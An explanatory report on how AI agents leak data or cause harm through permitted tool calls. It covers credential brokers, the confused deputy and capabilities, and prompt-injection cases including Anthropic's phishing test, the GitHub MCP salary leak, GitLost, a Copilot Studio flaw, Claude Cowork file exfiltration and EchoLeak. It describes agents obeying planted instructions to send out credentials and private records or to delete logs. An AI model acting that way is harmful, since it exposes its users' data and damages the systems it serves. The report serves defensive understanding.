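# Leaks and harm through permitted results and actions in AI agents

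## How agents are kept away from secrets and what they still receive

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools (searches, databases, email, code) to carry out a task for someone. Many of those tools require a login, and the simplest way to give the agent access is to hand it a password or key. Several large vendors now use a separate component that holds the secret, makes the call and returns only the result. Because the agent never has the secret, nobody can trick it into giving the secret away. But a misled agent can still send out data it is allowed to read or take damaging actions that its permissions allow, and someone can combine its answers to work out a fact that no single answer states. Parts of this problem are older than language models, and computer scientists were publishing on one of them in 1979.

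### Agents, tool calls and planted instructions

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly describe agentic systems as relying on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. They say designers intend these systems to run without constant human intervention.

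An agent's model only produces text. When it needs something done, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives the arguments for it. An ordinary program, called the harness, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it and either writes another request or finishes. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the manual for the company's Claude models, the model receives a description of each tool and the results it returns, but never the code that produces them. A designer can therefore put a credential in that code, where the model doesn't see it.

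A credential proves to a service that a caller has permission. It can be a password, an API key (a long string that a program sends in place of a password) or an access token, which often expires after a while. Many credentials work for anyone who holds them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a service receiving a fixed API key cannot tell the intended agent from one that somebody has taken over.

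Attackers seldom need to break into anything to take over an agent. They can use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may well do so. Database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives the instructions and the CV as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. David C argues that there may never be a complete fix, and that designers should treat a model as "inherently confusable". The phrase alludes to the "confused deputy", an old security term for a program misled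 into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

### One request through a credential broker

Many agents still hold their own keys. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many frameworks tell developers to keep API keys unencrypted in environment variables, which are settings that programs running in the same place can read. This is a problem because the agent can reveal the key as well as use it (Jin, Guo and Cheung, *CapSeal*, 2026).

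Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this problem in the first version of Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for long-running agents. The engineers had put everything into one container, a sealed-off space for running software, so code written by Claude ran alongside the credentials. An attacker who got Claude to read its own environment could take the tokens stored there and use them to open new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. The engineers call limiting what each token allows an obvious mitigation, but it depends on guessing what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable, so they moved the tokens out of its reach instead.

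Take a user who wants a digest of the week's messages from a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. She has already stored her Slack token in a vault, a secure store outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. The request then goes like this:

1. Claude writes a tool call with the name of the Slack tool and an input, say the channel and the dates.
2. The call goes to a dedicated proxy, a go-between program, which also receives a token that identifies the session.
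3. The proxy finds the user's Slack credential in the vault, attaches it to the request and calls Slack.
4. Slack checks the credential and answers, and the proxy passes the answer back.
5. Claude reads a string of text, which holds the messages.

Anthropic writes the whole exchange as execute(name, input) → string. Neither the model nor the harness ever handles the Slack credential. The vault and the proxy together act as a credential broker. The wider design, called credential isolation, keeps passwords, keys and tokens where the agent cannot read them.

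Many programs that run inside the sandbox expect to find a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes putting a meaningless placeholder in that variable and replacing it with the real secret only as the request leaves the sandbox. OpenAI does the same for its hosted agents, and Docker does so for its sandboxes. OpenAI also keeps two separate lists, one of the hosts that the sandbox may contact and one of the hosts that may receive the secret. An operator can protect a key well and still make poor decisions about where data may go.

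A broker reduces what an attacker gains by compromising an agent. A thief who copies a token has what *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that use secrets, defines as reusable authority, the capability to cause more than one operation at the service. The thief can use it from another computer, long after the agent has stopped, until someone revokes the token. With a broker, the attacker has to work through the agent's own calls. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes such a system for healthcare, an attacker who compromises the agent gains access to the proxy but not to the raw credentials. The proxy in that system also limits how often the agent may call, which destinations it may reach and how much it may send. Since all requests pass through one point, the operator can log them there, which Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists among the reasons for the design.

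The placeholder method has a documented gap: it protects secrets only in outgoing requests. Some services exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary token, and if a program in the sandbox makes that exchange, the token arrives there in plain text. The proxy has no general rule for detecting secrets in responses, so it passes the token through as the result the agent requested. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

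### Twenty-four thefts in twenty-five runs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise the company ran on itself in February 2026, which showed how easily an agent will give away a credential it can read. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. It included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps told Claude to read the file that holds the machine's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and across 25 retries Claude completed the theft 24 times.

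The 24 out of 25 result comes from one prompt in one setting, so it is not an estimate of how often attacks on Claude succeed. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5 to 6% after a hundred adaptive ones. The phishing prompt got past defences of that kind because they are built around what the user wants, and here the user had typed in the instruction. Anthropic's engineers concede that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. That seems right, and it suggests that better judgment in the model would help less than one might hope.

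If the credentials are in a vault outside the sandbox, the same prompt persuades Claude just as well, but Claude finds either no file or a placeholder, in which case it sends off a worthless string. This protection works however clever the prompt is, and whether the bad idea came from an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this theft. File boundaries would have kept the credentials folder away from the agent, and egress controls, which limit where data may go, would have blocked the sending.

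But if the prompt had contained a request for a customer list that the employee's task required, the vault would not have protected it. A file boundary could not block access to the list without also stopping the work. That leaves the egress controls, and Anthropic warns that the agent can send data to any address on an allowlist (the list of network addresses that the agent's environment may contact). Attackers got data past such lists in both Claude Cowork and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

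### What the broker leaves alone

An agent behind a broker still chooses the calls and reads the results. In an example from OpenAI's instructions, a program in the sandbox requests the details of the logged-in account from the code-hosting site GitHub. The program receives the account details in full, although it gets only a placeholder if it prints its own credential.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the theft of a token and the misuse of an agent's authority as separate threats, and describes the second with the words "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Access checks don't assess intent, so a service that receives a valid credential and a permitted operation complies. Tokens that work only for a caller that also controls a matching cryptographic key make a stolen copy much less useful, but they don't prove that the model picked the tool for a purpose its user would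 approve. Checking the logs afterwards is not much help either. Anthropic observes that once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized call.

From here on, this report therefore assumes that the agent may be compromised even when every access check works. A compromised agent has the same permissions as before, but an attacker steers its choices. This is a design premise, not a claim that most agents are compromised most of the time. Official guidance recommends a similar assumption. The Australian Signals Directorate document, written by six agencies, compares such an agent to an insider threat, a trusted employee who has turned, because it can use its legitimate access to do damage while seeming to work normally. David C tells designers to imagine the worst that could happen if they gave the attacker the agent's tools directly.

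Under that assumption, four routes to harm remain open. The first is sending out permitted results. For example, a dental practice gives its agent access to the appointment book and the office mailbox so that it can send reminders. Someone posing as a patient sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and emails the sender next month's appointments, including names and treatments. The practice had given the agent permission both to read the book and to send mail.

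Aggregation is the combining of results that are harmless one by one into something sensitive. A household agent can read a parcel notice with the family's address on it and a calendar entry showing that the whole family will be abroad from 3 to 17 August. A burglar with both pieces of information would know where to go and when. Ordinary permissions cover each source separately, and there may be no rule for the combination. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and who may see the combined answer. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and still invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

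In the parcel example, the results stated both facts, but people can also infer facts that no result states. For example, an office agent has no access to personnel files, but it can look up door passes and IT bookings. One employee's pass stops working on Friday, and the IT desk expects his laptop back that afternoon. A colleague who asks about both can work out, before the employee's team has heard, that he is leaving. The colleague asks only questions that the system permits, and the leak involves no planted text or outside attacker. Statistical databases have the same weakness. The best-known modern response is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any answer.

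The last route needs no secrets. Suppose a restaurant's booking agent is allowed to cancel reservations because guests change their plans. Someone enters an instruction in the "special requests" box to cancel every table on Saturday night, and the agent does so. Each cancellation is an authorized action, meaning one that the system's access checks permit, regardless of who prompted it. The six agencies describe a more serious case, in which a company gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, but the system checks the agent's permissions, which allow the deletion.

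### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the usual account of when an attacker can steal data through an agent. It names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to read private data and send it out. The dental practice's agent has all three capabilities. Its mailbox alone provides two of them, since strangers can write to it and the agent can reply.

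External communication is the hardest of the three to define. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click, and he considers the possible channels almost limitless. He has little faith in products that promise to filter out planted instructions. He argues that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. He advises people who assemble agents from other people's tools to avoid the combination. This is safe advice, but it gives up much of an assistant's usefulness, since people mostly want one to read private data and deal with the outside world.

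A credential broker leaves an agent with all three capabilities. It keeps the credential out of the agent's reach, but the agent can still access other private data, such as the appointment book.

Willison's test is also limited to data theft. The restaurant would still have lost Saturday's tables if its agent had had no private data and no way to contact the outside world.

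## Hardy's compiler and the GitHub connector: programs misled into using their own authority

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about a lost billing file. Hardy calls the story nearly true and says it happened about eleven years earlier. The program was an ordinary compiler that could not read or follow instructions in English, but it did serious damage with a permission its owners had given it for a good reason.

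### The billing file at Tymshare

Tymshare rented out time on its computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can execute. Tymshare's engineers had installed it in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

The engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave it a permission called "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in the directory where it was installed.

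SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL. A customer who had learned the file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

The system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. It did not check whether the customer who had picked the file could write to it. The customer could not, so that check would have saved the file.

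Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write outside the customer's own directory, it would block people who have good reasons to send output elsewhere. If it refused to write debugging output in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to that directory, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. A ban on BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared.

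He also points out that the output code was correct when written. It became dangerous only when somebody added the licence, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile the rules for opening files kept growing. Every new permission made some secure program insecure, while new restrictions always broke a legitimate one. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

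### Ambient authority and capabilities

The problem, according to Hardy, is that the compiler "serves two masters". The people who run the system give it the right to write to STAT, and the customer gives it the right to write the debugging file. When it opens a file, it cannot specify which of these rights it is using.

Security engineers call this arrangement ambient authority. A program names a resource and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on the program's identity. All of the program's rights apply to every request it makes, regardless of where the resource's name came from. On most everyday computers, including Windows and Unix machines, a program can generally open any file that the person who started it can open.

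Tymshare's first fix was a system call to "switch hats". Before opening a file, the compiler could choose whether to use its own authority or the customer's. If it chose the customer's, a request to write to BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had kinds of authority other than file access. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalize the fix.

Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. Under his scheme, the system's owners give the compiler a capability for STAT, and a customer who wants debugging output hands over a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output. A customer who wants to damage BILL doesn't have a capability for that file. Knowing its name isn't enough to open it, so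 the compiler doesn't have to check anything.

Hardy had worried that capabilities would fill up the computer's storage, but he reports that the finished systems were usually smaller than conventional ones because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he was not neutral, since he was the senior architect of Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system. He concedes that systems that added capabilities on top of traditional permissions sometimes had the drawbacks of both.

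### What capabilities would do for an agent

A credential broker like the one that fetched the Slack messages can give an agent the same kind of ambient authority that the home files license gave the compiler. The proxy attaches the credential regardless of what prompted the call, so every request can use the permission behind it.

Capabilities would remove part of the danger. Suppose a user gives the agent a capability for one folder with each task. If a stranger's email then mentions a different folder, the agent can't open it, because the stranger has supplied the folder's name without the right to open it. Hardy's customer also supplied only a file's name, but the compiler used its own right to write to that file.

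An agent can still leak data when the user has properly given it both a private source and a public outlet. For example, a charity's director might ask an agent to read the comments on last year's thank-you page and write a new page that gives the number of donors in each town. The agent needs one capability to read the donor database and another to edit the website. One comment contains an instruction to list each donor's name and gift as well, and the agent follows it.

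The director gave the agent both capabilities for this task, and the agent used each on its intended resource, so the commenter borrowed no right in Hardy's sense. A narrower grant, such as a query that returns only totals, would have prevented the leak, but somebody has to think of such a grant for every task.

The compiler also had an advantage over an agent because its programmers had written separate code for statistics and debugging output, so they could permanently attach the right capability to each. An agent's model chooses which tool to use for each purpose as it works, based on everything it has read, including the comments.

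Hardy also describes a "companion problem", in which anyone who runs a program gives it their own authority. Trojan horses (harmful programs that pose as useful ones) rely on this. An agent that works through its user's account resembles this problem at least as much as it resembles the compiler case. All its rights come from one person, who wanted it to have them, and the trouble comes from the text that influences how it uses them.

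### A salary in a public pull request

Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated this with a widely used product in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub keeps software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue". People propose changes through "pull requests", which everyone can read if the repository is public. GitHub's connector, the GitHub MCP server, lets agents read and write repositories, issues and pull requests. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.

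Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs set up a demonstration GitHub account with one public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and sensitive information about the owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Then they posted an issue in the Pacman repository with instructions for any agent that read it. Acting as the owner, they asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.

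Claude went through the list until it reached the planted issue. It then read data from the private repositories and opened a pull request in the Pacman repository that included some of that data. Anyone on the internet could then read the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

Every stage relied on a valid permission:

| What happened | Whose permission covered it |
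|---|---|
| An outsider posted an issue in the public repository | The outsider's own, since GitHub allows anyone to do this |
| The owner asked the agent to look at the issues | The owner's, over their own account |
| The agent read the issues | The owner's, though the issues were public anyway |
| The agent read the private repositories | The owner's, which the agent had through the connector |
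| The agent opened a public pull request with private facts in it | The owner's again, since the owner could write there |
| The outsider read the pull request | The outsider's own, since the repository was public |

The access token never leaked, and the attacker didn't need it because the agent fetched and published the data itself. A credential broker between Claude and GitHub would not have changed the result. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack used no bug in the connector, which gave the agent access to private data because it works on the user's account.

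GitHub's checks resemble the one at Tymshare. They confirmed that the account was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one. They did not cover who wanted the salary in a pull request, and GitHub had no way to determine that. One connector gave the account all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Hardy's remedy would have worked here, because the owner had asked about a single public repository, and an agent with a capability for that repository alone could not have opened the private ones. The remedy would not help a developer who wants an agent to fix a bug in a public repository using code from a private one. That agent needs access to both, so it is in the same position as the charity's agent.

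The user could also have stopped the leak. Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says, without giving a figure, that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation protects users only if they check every detail of the action, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls.

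The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed, because the researchers built the account themselves and report no success rate over repeated attempts. They were also promoting a scanner that finds such weaknesses and a product that blocks them. These limitations cast little doubt on the mechanism, which depends only on documented features of GitHub and a model that follows text it shouldn't.

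### The repairs

Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also proposes a rule, enforced while the agent runs, that limits each session to one repository. Either measure would have kept the salary private. The company says the session rule preserves full functionality within authorized boundaries, but this is overstated, since a developer whose task involves two repositories can no longer do it in one session. The company also recommends continuously monitoring the traffic between agents and their tools. DevClass doubts that security tools of this kind are a complete fix.

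Invariant Labs had argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing its server, but GitHub has since made several changes. GitHub (2025) announced in August that the connector would scan tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access tokens, and block any call that contained one. Users can override the block. GitHub admits in the announcement that scanning won't stop leaks of other data. The pull request in the demonstration would probably have gone through, because a salary or a travel plan doesn't look like an access token.

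In a second announcement, in December, GitHub (2025) addressed the planted text. GitHub now strips invisible characters and hidden passages from issues and pull requests before a model reads them. This removes instructions that a human reader would never see, but leaves visible ones in place. GitHub also added an optional "Lockdown mode", in which an agent working on a public repository receives only content from people with push access (the right to change the code directly). With this setting on, Claude would not have received the planted issue.

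When someone proposed such a filter in 2025, DevClass called it interesting but crude, because it would probably hide many useful contributions. According to GitHub's documentation for its automated workflows, owners with other controls in place can safely switch Lockdown mode off for jobs such as sorting incoming issues, catching spam and drafting plans from what people have reported. These jobs require an agent to read what strangers write, so the filter gives the most protection to agents that don't need that text.

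A newer approach labels the data itself. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes work done with GitHub, addresses the same attack. The connector can now mark results as public or private and as trusted or untrusted, and a policy can stop an agent that has read both private and untrusted material from posting in public. This would prevent the charity's leak, which capabilities fail to prevent. But the labels have no effect until another program acts on them, and according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for the labelling code, a separate service does this. Microsoft describes the enforcement in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, as experimental and says it does not yet cover every tool.

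The pattern appeared again in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product that runs agents automatically. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that the security company Noma examined. The workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers, who named the flaw GitLost, wrote an issue that led the agent to put private content in a public comment.

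In the 2025 demonstration the owner had to ask Claude a question, but this workflow started by itself. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix the flaw. That may be true of the model's susceptibility to being misled, but the danger here also came from the choice of permissions. An agent that replies to public issues seldom needs to read every private repository in the organization, and without that access this one would have had nothing private to post.

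### The Copilot Studio form

In November 2025 another security company, Capsule, found a similar weakness in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describes Capsule's test of an agent that handled submissions to a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and documents. Capsule planted instructions in a comment field open to the public. Copilot Studio combined the comment with the agent's own instructions without cleaning it, and the agent treated the planted text as part of those instructions. It looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed the data through Outlook to an outside address.

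Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data went out anyway. Data loss prevention software, which is supposed to catch outgoing sensitive material, raised no alarm because the agent had used a legitimate Outlook action that the system treated as authorized.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and deployed a patch on 15 January 2026. A week later the flaw entered the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2026-21520. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and says an attacker needed no login. Two days after the flaw was listed, the US cyber security agency CISA added a note that recorded no exploitation. Because Copilot Studio runs only as a hosted service, Microsoft could apply the patch itself.

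The patch dealt with the route that Capsule had reported, from the SharePoint form to the agent. The leak in the VentureBeat headline happened in Capsule's proof of concept, and the article offers no evidence that the patched version leaked, though the headline could suggest that the patch failed.

The critics object more broadly that patches alone cannot eliminate this type of flaw, because an agent that may read private records and send email can be misled through some other text. The article's best evidence comes from another company's product, Salesforce's Agentforce. In September 2025 Salesforce closed one leak by restricting the web addresses that could receive data. Capsule later extracted customer records by email instead, without reaching a limit on how many it could take.

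Salesforce recommended that a human approve the agent's actions. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, replied that an agent whose every operation needs approval isn't really an agent. Approving every operation would be inconvenient, but companies could require approval only for messages that leave the organization. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) similarly recommends limiting or reviewing outgoing transfers when an agent is working from untrusted input.

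Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance had raised a related complaint about an earlier Copilot Studio flaw. Microsoft's fix stopped their attack, but their tests suggested that it worked mainly by filtering out malicious prompts, including the ones they had reported. Their findings don't show how the January patch works, but they explain why some security researchers aren't reassured when a particular prompt no longer succeeds. Capsule also had a commercial interest, since it launched publicly on the day it disclosed the flaw, with a product that inspects an agent's tool calls before they run.

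### Permissions or the model

Researchers disagree about what has failed in these cases. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats prompt injection as a way around authorization and a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow untrusted text. It points out that an inbox or a repository is both a resource the agent needs permission to use and a source of text that an outsider may have written. A proper check on a tool call would therefore consider both what the user has delegated and whether the text that prompted the call is entitled to draw on that authority, whereas GitHub's checks covered only the delegation.

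Invariant Labs reaches a similar conclusion from its own test. It argues that a model's general safety training cannot cover the security rules of every organization that uses it, so the surrounding system has to provide the protection. Its evidence is that a fairly simple injection worked on Claude 4 Opus, which it calls highly aligned. But this evidence also supports the view that general training could provide the protection, because a human assistant would know without a written policy not to publish the boss's salary in response to a stranger's bug report.

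On that opposite view, the fault lies in the model. DevClass quotes Willison as saying that "LLMs will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens" (tokens here are the small pieces of text a model reads, not access tokens). If a model could reliably tell its user's wishes from other text it came across, the owner of the Pacman repository could have left the permissions as they were. Microsoft's CVE entry likewise classifies the Copilot Studio flaw as command injection rather than an authorization weakness. In command injection, a program fails to neutralize dangerous input before treating it as a command. If David C is right that a language model has no strict boundary between commands and data, that category may wrongly imply that there is one to restore.

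The dispute hardly matters for the GitHub demonstration, because either fix would have been enough. A model better at recognising malicious instructions would have ignored the issue, and narrower permissions would have prevented the leak even with a model that was easily fooled. Anthropic's phishing exercise favours the authorization view, because the harmful prompt came from the user, and a model that ignored only strangers' instructions would still have followed it. The charity's agent is a problem for the authorization view, at least if authorization means permission to use each resource. The agent had every permission it needed, and only better judgment or a check on where the data was going would have kept the donors' names off the website.

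"Authorization failure" is also a slightly misleading name for what happened on GitHub, since each check was correct for what it covered, but no rule governed how the permissions could be combined. An operator who has to choose where to start should probably start with permissions, because operators can narrow an agent's access today but can't buy a model that never follows planted text.

That advice is easiest to apply when one permission is plainly excessive, as with the private repositories in the Pacman demonstration, and much harder to apply when every permission is reasonable but the combination causes harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limiting aggregation and enforcing rules while an agent runs as the field's two main unsolved problems.

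## Claude Cowork and EchoLeak: data sent out through approved addresses

When an agent has to read both private files and text from strangers, its operator can still try to control where the data goes, usually with an egress allowlist, which is a list of approved addresses. Anthropic used one in Claude Cowork, and Microsoft used a similar list in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers got private data out of both products through approved addresses that belonged to the vendors.

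### The virtual machine around Cowork

Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work that runs on the user's own computer and works on the files in a folder the user chooses. In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic explains that Cowork's users are less likely than programmers to understand the commands an agent runs, so it makes little sense to ask them to approve each one. The company wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on the user's judgment.

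It therefore put Claude in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. On the user's disk, Claude could reach only the chosen folder and a folder of its own settings. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine in the keychain, the real computer's store for passwords and keys. A proxy checked outgoing traffic against the allowlist.

Anthropic later moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine because Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code Claude executes still runs inside the virtual machine, under the same file and network controls.

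The allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't function without it.

### A loan estimate in someone else's account

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed how to get a user's file out of Cowork. In its example, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property papers, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user also uploads a document that poses as a "skill", a file of instructions that teaches Claude a particular kind of work. The document also contains instructions in text that a person can't see. When the user asks Claude to analyse the property papers with the skill, Claude reads the hidden text too.

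The hidden text included an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the hidden instructions and used the key to upload a loan estimate through Anthropic's Files API, which stores documents. The user did not have to approve any step. The file, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, went to the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

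PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a second scenario, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 sent customer records out by the same route. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model, and neither it nor Anthropic describes a real victim.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, described the weakness in October 2025, before Cowork's release. It was then in the ordinary Claude chat product, which can also run code, and Rehberger showed that it could be used to extract the user's most recent conversation. He reported the flaw to Anthropic on 25 October, and the company closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days later Anthropic said that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have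 closed the report. According to PromptArmor, the flaw was still there when Cowork came out.

Rehberger rejected the "model safety" label, writing, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." His tests show why the label mattered. The attack worked on the first try. Claude then refused the planted instructions for some time, apparently because an API key in plain view looked suspicious, but Rehberger eventually found a disguise that worked. Anthropic later said the model's defences couldn't have helped in the Cowork case because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. That seems too strong, since an unfamiliar key was unusual enough for Claude to refuse several of Rehberger's attempts.

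### Why the protections didn't stop it

The virtual machine kept Claude away from the rest of the disk, but the loan estimate was in the folder the user had chosen to share. Researchers later found a way out of the virtual machine on Macs, according to the OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026).

The keychain also worked, but the attacker did not need the user's credentials. The attacker supplied a different key in a document, which credential isolation does not prevent, and that key determined whose account would receive the file.

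The proxy was the only remaining check. It compared the upload's destination with the allowlist and let the file through because Anthropic's API was on the list. Anthropic's engineers wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

### What an allowlist entry permits

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of destinations that Claude could safely contact. It now thinks "capability grant" is a better description, because an entry permits every function available at that address. Cowork needed the approved address to send requests to the model, but the same entry also let it upload files to any Anthropic account.

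"Capability" has a looser meaning here than in Hardy's paper, because an allowlist entry covers a whole service and everyone's accounts on it. An operator who adds an entry therefore has to consider both whether the company behind the address is honest and whether an attacker could use the service to collect data. An attacker can do this if strangers can open accounts there and the service stores what it receives.

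*45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, by Willison, collects other examples. The email assistant Superhuman let its answers load images from the address of Google Docs. Google Forms shares that address and stores data sent to it in a web request, so a planted email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. The default allowlist of Google's programming tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can set up a page and record the requests it receives.

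An entry can also become dangerous without anyone editing the list. The Salesforce leak of September 2025 went through an approved address whose registration had expired, and the researchers who found the leak had registered the address themselves.

Anthropic's second lesson from the Cowork incident is that the software a company builds for itself is often the weakest part. The virtual machine came from established suppliers and held, while the custom proxy failed. The incident supports this lesson less well than the first, because any other supplier's proxy would have let the same upload through if it had the same list of approved addresses and checked only destinations.

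### The session-token check

To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API. Each Cowork session has its own token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, so it rejects a request if Claude tries to use a key from a planted document. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, which could have been another way to send data out.

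The check had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers don't have the information needed to make it. When the loan estimate arrived, the server received a valid key and a file to store in the key's account. Customers make requests like that all the time, and nothing in this one showed that the file came from someone else's computer. Inside the virtual machine, every request comes from this user's session, so a key that Anthropic didn't issue for that session must have come from somewhere else.

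This is close to Rehberger's suggestion in October that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. It is a good fix because nobody has to recognise a malicious document or judge whether a file is sensitive. If Claude is misled into uploading a file with the session's token, the file doesn't go to the attacker's account.

The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so it would presumably not survive if the agent gained full control of the machine's operating system. Anthropic says that two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate from outside the operating system and would survive even then.

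The check also covers only one address. Rehberger warned that other entries on the list he examined might allow similar attacks. That list was for installing software packages and included GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. A session token for Anthropic's API can't prevent similar attacks through GitHub, so each service would need its own rule about which accounts the agent may use.

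### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and giving the model whatever seems relevant. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research team Aim Labs got data out of Copilot with a single email.

The email came from outside the company. Its instructions were worded as if for the employee and didn't mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email and internal material. The instructions led Copilot to include an image in its answer and to put the most sensitive information it had into the image's web address. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser would request that address and send the information with it.

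Two safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The Copilot page also let the browser load images only from approved addresses, which did not include the attacker's server. But one approved address belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a preview service that would fetch any web address named in a request. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the stolen data.

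Aim Labs had first found a SharePoint address that did the same, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, whereas the Teams route required no click.

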